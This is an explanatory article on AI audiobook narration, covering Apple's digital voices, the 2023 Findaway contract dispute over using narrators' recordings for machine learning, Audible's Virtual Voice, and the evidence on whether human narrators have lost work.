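Apple argued that few books become audiobooks, "leaving millions of titles unheard", because independent authors and small publishers often can't afford to record them. It called digital narration a "valuable complement" to professional narration and promised to keep adding human-narrated titles, as The Bookseller reported.

This is a good argument for books that would never have had a narrator. Suppose an author pays the union minimum of $2,500 for a ten-hour novel and earns $3 on each copy sold. She has to sell about 830 copies to get her money back, which could take 20 years for a novel that sells a few dozen a year. With free narration, she makes a profit on the first copy.

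The argument is weaker for a novel that sells a few thousand copies, because its author can afford a narrator but may prefer to keep the money. Apple's rules did not exclude such books. Boing Boing expected Apple to replace voice actors with cheaper software, but the narrator Matt Jamie said he was "not losing any sleep".

Other critics said software could not do the job well. The literary agent Carly Watters told the Guardian that AI narration is "not what customers want to listen to". In Popular Science's *Apple introduces AI audiobook narrators*, the novelist Jeff VanderMeer said that narrators ask him questions and adjust their reading after talking to him, and that he learns something about his own fiction in the process. He chooses human narrators whenever his contracts let him.

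But VanderMeer is a bestselling author, and publishers will pay to have his books narrated. The self-published novels in Apple's first batch often would have had no audiobook without AI narration. Apple may be right that a synthetic reading is better than none, even if VanderMeer is right that a human one is better.

Apple's label also drew criticism. In *AI-narrated audiobooks are here*, Vincent (2023) found the voices so "warm, natural, animated" that listeners might not realize they were artificial. Vincent thought that even Apple's compulsory notice, which included the phrase "based on a human narrator", left it unclear who or what was reading.

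### The Findaway contract

Findaway Voices, which Spotify has owned since June 2022, helps authors find narrators and distributes the finished audiobooks to shops, including Apple's. In early February 2023, authors and narrators began sharing a screenshot of a clause in its distribution agreement. *Findaway Voices “Stealing” Rights From Authors and Narrators?* (Barnum, 2023) printed the clause in full.

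The clause gave Apple a license to use audiobook files for "machine learning training and models". Apple could not pass the license on to another company, and the rights holder could revoke it by writing to Findaway. Writer Beware's *Findaway Voices, Machine Learning, and the New Rights Frontier* (2023) reports that the clause dated back to at least 2019, according to authors who had kept old copies of the agreement. One of them had missed it because it was in an appendix that seemed to be about hate speech.

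The rights holder is normally the author or publisher, so most narrators could not refuse or revoke the license. Findaway's agreement with narrators did not mention machine learning, according to Writer Beware. Some narrators had no agreement with Findaway because authors had hired them directly and used Findaway only to distribute the recordings. The narrator Laura Horowitz complained in a widely shared video that Apple was using her voice without her consent or any payment. She could only ask authors to opt out on her behalf.

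Authors received nothing for the license either. Barnum assumed Apple had paid Findaway, though neither company had confirmed it. She pointed out that authors who paid for human narration were helping to improve software that Apple offered to other authors for free. Draft2Digital, Apple's partner for self-published books, even recommended Findaway to authors who preferred a human narrator.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, met Findaway in the second week of February. It argued that neither authors nor publishers could license a performer's voice for machine learning, and that any contract clause allowing this was unenforceable until the companies had bargained with the union. By 14 February it had told members that Findaway and Apple had "immediately agreed to halt any/all use of files for machine learning purposes". The halt covered all files going back to the start of the practice.

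It is less clear whose recordings the halt protected. TechSpot's *Voice actors lament Apple's misuse of their work for AI training* said it covered union members' files, but the union's statement included no such limit. In May, Findaway told an author that "all Findaway Voices audiobooks" had been opted out. If that was accurate, the halt also protected narrators outside the union.

According to MusicTech's *Apple and Findaway hit pause on training machines with audiobooks*, the union was still negotiating over pay, safe storage of the recordings and limits on any future use. Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, described the practice as "literally taking the words out of our mouths without our consent".

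### What Apple did with the recordings

Apple may have done less than the contract allowed. The agreement to stop using the files suggests that Apple had been using at least some of them, since there would otherwise have been little to stop. But Apple has not said which recordings it used, how many, or whether it used any of them to make Madison and Jackson, its first two voices.

Recordings can help build a synthetic voice that sounds nothing like the person who made them. Developers often train speech software on many hours of recordings by different people, so that it learns where readers pause and which words they stress, and then use one person's recordings to give it a particular voice. Apple could have used Findaway's audiobooks for the first step and a narrator it had hired for the second. Narrators who listened to Madison for traces of their own voices would then have heard none,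 even if Apple had trained the software on their recordings.

Apple was looking for narrators to hire. Edoardo Ballerini, a well-known audiobook narrator, told Slate that Apple had approached people he knew about making AI copies of their voices and that some had refused, according to gHacks' *Audiobook Narrators fear losing their voices to Apple’s AI*. Others apparently agreed. The narrators behind Apple's voices may therefore have consented and been paid, whatever happened to the Findaway recordings.

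The halt may also have come too late to make much difference. After a developer stops using a recording, software already trained on it keeps what it learned. Undoing that usually means retraining the software without the recording, and the union did not say that Apple had agreed to do so.

### The contract after the halt

The clause was still in Findaway's agreement in May 2023, when the company asked authors to accept an updated version. The author who had been told that every audiobook was opted out asked why the clause remained and got no answer.

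Spotify replaced the whole agreement in February 2024. The first draft of the new agreement gave Spotify an irrevocable license to create "derivative works" from audiobooks without paying royalties, which alarmed authors and narrators because such works might have included a copy of the narrator's voice. Spotify rewrote the license the next day, as Writer Beware's *Outrage Over New Terms of Use at Findaway Voices Forces Change* recounts. The revised terms do not let Spotify use an audiobook to create "a new, machine-generated voice without your permission".

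This was an improvement, but "your" refers to the person who uploads the audiobook, so an author could still give permission without asking the narrator, unless their contract prevented it. Writer Beware also wondered whether the word "new" left Spotify free to copy an existing voice.

The dispute made others check their contracts. SAG-AFTRA assured members that Audible and ACX, its marketplace for narrators, had not granted AI rights to anyone. In March 2023 the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, added a clause to its model contract that bars publishers from using or licensing books for machine learning. The publisher Tantor told one of its authors that it distributed through Findaway under a separate agreement without the disputed clause.

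### From Audible's ban to Virtual Voice

Audible's ban on synthetic voices had protected narrators at the largest seller of audiobooks, though Literary Hub recalls that pessimists in the trade suspected it would not last. They were proved right in November 2023, when Amazon, which owns Audible, announced a test of Virtual Voice, a free service that turns self-published Kindle ebooks into audiobooks. By May 2024, Bloomberg had found more than 40,000 audiobooks on Audible labeled Virtual Voice.

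In May 2025, Audible extended AI narration to selected publishers. It offered them more than 100 voices in English, Spanish, French and Italian, and let them either make the audiobooks themselves or have Audible do it. Large publishers can usually afford narrators for their new books, so this offer threatens narrators' work more directly than Virtual Voice does. But publishers also own thousands of older titles that have never had an audio edition.

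Findaway changed its policy a month after Amazon did. On 5 December 2023, only ten months after the dispute over its contract, it announced that it was distributing audiobooks with digital narration, according to the references in *Navigating AI audiobook narration*, a study of the Canadian market. In February 2025, Spotify began accepting audiobooks made with ElevenLabs, whose software can narrate in 29 languages. Spotify already accepted audiobooks made with Google's auto-narration.

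These services differ in price and in who can use them, but all of them tell buyers that the voice is synthetic.

| Service | Who could use it at launch | Price | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple digital narration | Authors and publishers with English ebooks in Apple's store, through an approved partner | Free | "Narrated by Apple Books", with a notice about the digital voice |
| Google auto-narration | Publishers in six countries | Free during the trial | Auto-narrated |
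| Amazon Virtual Voice | Invited self-publishing authors in the United States | Free | Virtual Voice |
| ElevenLabs, sold through Spotify | ElevenLabs customers | $99 a month for about 500 minutes | Narrated by a digital voice |

ElevenLabs costs about $12 per finished hour, or $120 for the ten-hour novel if the author needs no second attempts, compared with the $1,600 DeepZen charged in 2021. An author who pays ElevenLabs also gets a file to sell in several shops, which Apple doesn't allow with its free recording.

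Apple's service has grown slowly by comparison and still accepts only books in English. Apple doesn't seem to have published sales figures or a count of its digitally narrated titles. The best public indication of the catalog's size is still the "hundreds" that Ingram mentioned around the time of the launch, so nobody outside Apple can say how it compares with Amazon's today.

Even Amazon's 40,000 titles are a measure of supply and only weak evidence of demand. Authors who can make a recording for free have reason to do so even for a book that may never sell a copy. Thousands of AI audiobooks could therefore affect narrators less than a few hundred that replace human readings of popular novels.

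### Publishers in 2026

The most recent broad survey of the industry comes from a white paper the Frankfurt Book Fair released in September 2026. Cox (2026) reports in *Who is Narrating the Future?* that the consultancy Dosdoce questioned 85 professionals in Europe, the Americas, Africa and the Middle East, half of them from production studios. The survey found that 85% used AI somewhere in audio production, but only 17% used it in more than six phases of the work.

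The 85% figure includes studios that record a human reader and use AI only to find mistakes in the audio, so it is not the share of companies that use synthetic narrators. The survey covers podcasts and audio dramas as well as audiobooks, and 85 people are too few to represent a global industry precisely.

Suppliers of the technology promise savings of 85% to 95%, but respondents reported only 20% to 50% in their second and third years of using AI. The white paper suggests that this may be because many companies use AI for only one or two stages of production. They could save that much without replacing the narrator, since ACX estimates that editing and listening back take 4.2 of the 6.2 hours of work behind each finished hour of audio. AI may therefore threaten audio editors' jobs as much as narrators'.

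The respondents say they use AI alongside people, not to replace them. Most of them are companies that hire narrators, so they have an interest in saying this. But they also face restrictions from literary agents, publishers and authors, which make up half of the barriers to wider use that the white paper lists. An author like VanderMeer can use his contract to keep a synthetic voice off his books, even if his publisher would prefer one.

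Some companies are adopting AI narration cautiously. On 10 November 2026, the German audiobook publisher Argon started a series of classics condensed to 30 minutes with the help of AI and read by ElevenLabs voices, according to *argon startet KI-Experiment longstoryshort um Klassiker der Backlist zu bewerben* (2026). The first three are based on works by Heinrich Mann, Marie von Ebner-Eschenbach and Arthur Schnitzler. Each costs €0.99 and directs listeners to Argon's unabridged recording by a human narrator.

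Argon uses only licensed voices, and its editors check and revise every text. It identifies the audiobooks as AI productions on the cover, in the product description and in a spoken announcement. Its publisher, Heike Schmidtke, believes that AI can't match the depth of a human interpretation and never will. Argon is nevertheless selling the series, using the AI readings to advertise the human ones. If this works, AI narration will increase sales of narrators' recordings, but some customers may be satisfied with a half-hour AI reading of Heinrich Mann and not buy a human one.

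### Famous voices

Narrators can also license clones of their own voices, as some apparently agreed to do for Apple. The best-known examples involve people who were already famous. In June 2026, *From cloning romance authors to YouTube piracy, AI is transforming audiobooks* (Weber, 2026) discussed a clone of Barbara Cartland, the British romance novelist who died in 2000. In July 2026, a licensed clone of the actor Michael Caine's voice narrated the *Odyssey*.

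A license solves the problem of consent for the person whose voice is cloned, if that person is alive to give it, but it does much less for other narrators. Caine's fame makes a clone of his voice worth paying for, but a customer who wants a pleasant, unknown baritone can choose among hundreds of synthetic ones and has little reason to pay much for any of them. A clone of a star may even take work from a lesser-known narrator who would otherwise have read the book. Weber found voice actors worried about losing skilled jobs and about cloning that infringes their rights.

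### Have narrators lost work?

Some narrators have probably lost work to AI, but nobody seems to have measured how many. In the clearest account, a narrator who commented on Writer Beware's article said that at least one client had canceled a booking without explanation, and that an AI-narrated version of the same book appeared a few weeks later. If the account is accurate, the narrator lost that job to AI. One case can't show how often this happens, though, and narrators who have lost work to AI are more likely to write such comments than those who haven't.

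Most of the other evidence concerns what narrators expect. The voice actor Andy Garcia-Ruse said it felt "like a violation" for companies to use narrators' recordings to train something meant to replace them. His fear is reasonable, especially since Ahrens-Schwabe and colleagues concluded from their listening experiment that AI voices are, for listeners, a "viable substitute" for human narrators. But a publisher may still choose a human narrator because of its contracts, its reputation or a star narrator's following.

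The market figures are also inconclusive. American audiobook sales reached $2.43 billion in 2025, which doesn't suggest that human narration has collapsed, but the total doesn't show how much of the money reached narrators. The union minimum on ACX appears to have risen slightly, but that doesn't show how many hours of work are available at the new rate.

Any losses have probably fallen mostly on beginners. A new narrator often starts with low-budget, self-published novels, which Apple and Amazon offer to narrate for free. Many of these books would have had no audio edition otherwise, but some would have gone to a beginner who accepted a low fee or a share of the royalties. Established narrators could stay fully booked for years while fewer newcomers got the practice they needed to join them.

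ACX could show whether human narrators have lost work, because it knows how many finished hours they record through it each year, what they earn, and how many are recording their first book. Total sales and catalog counts would not show this. A fall in the number of first-time narrators after November 2023, when Amazon announced Virtual Voice, would be much better evidence of lost work than the number of AI audiobooks on sale.
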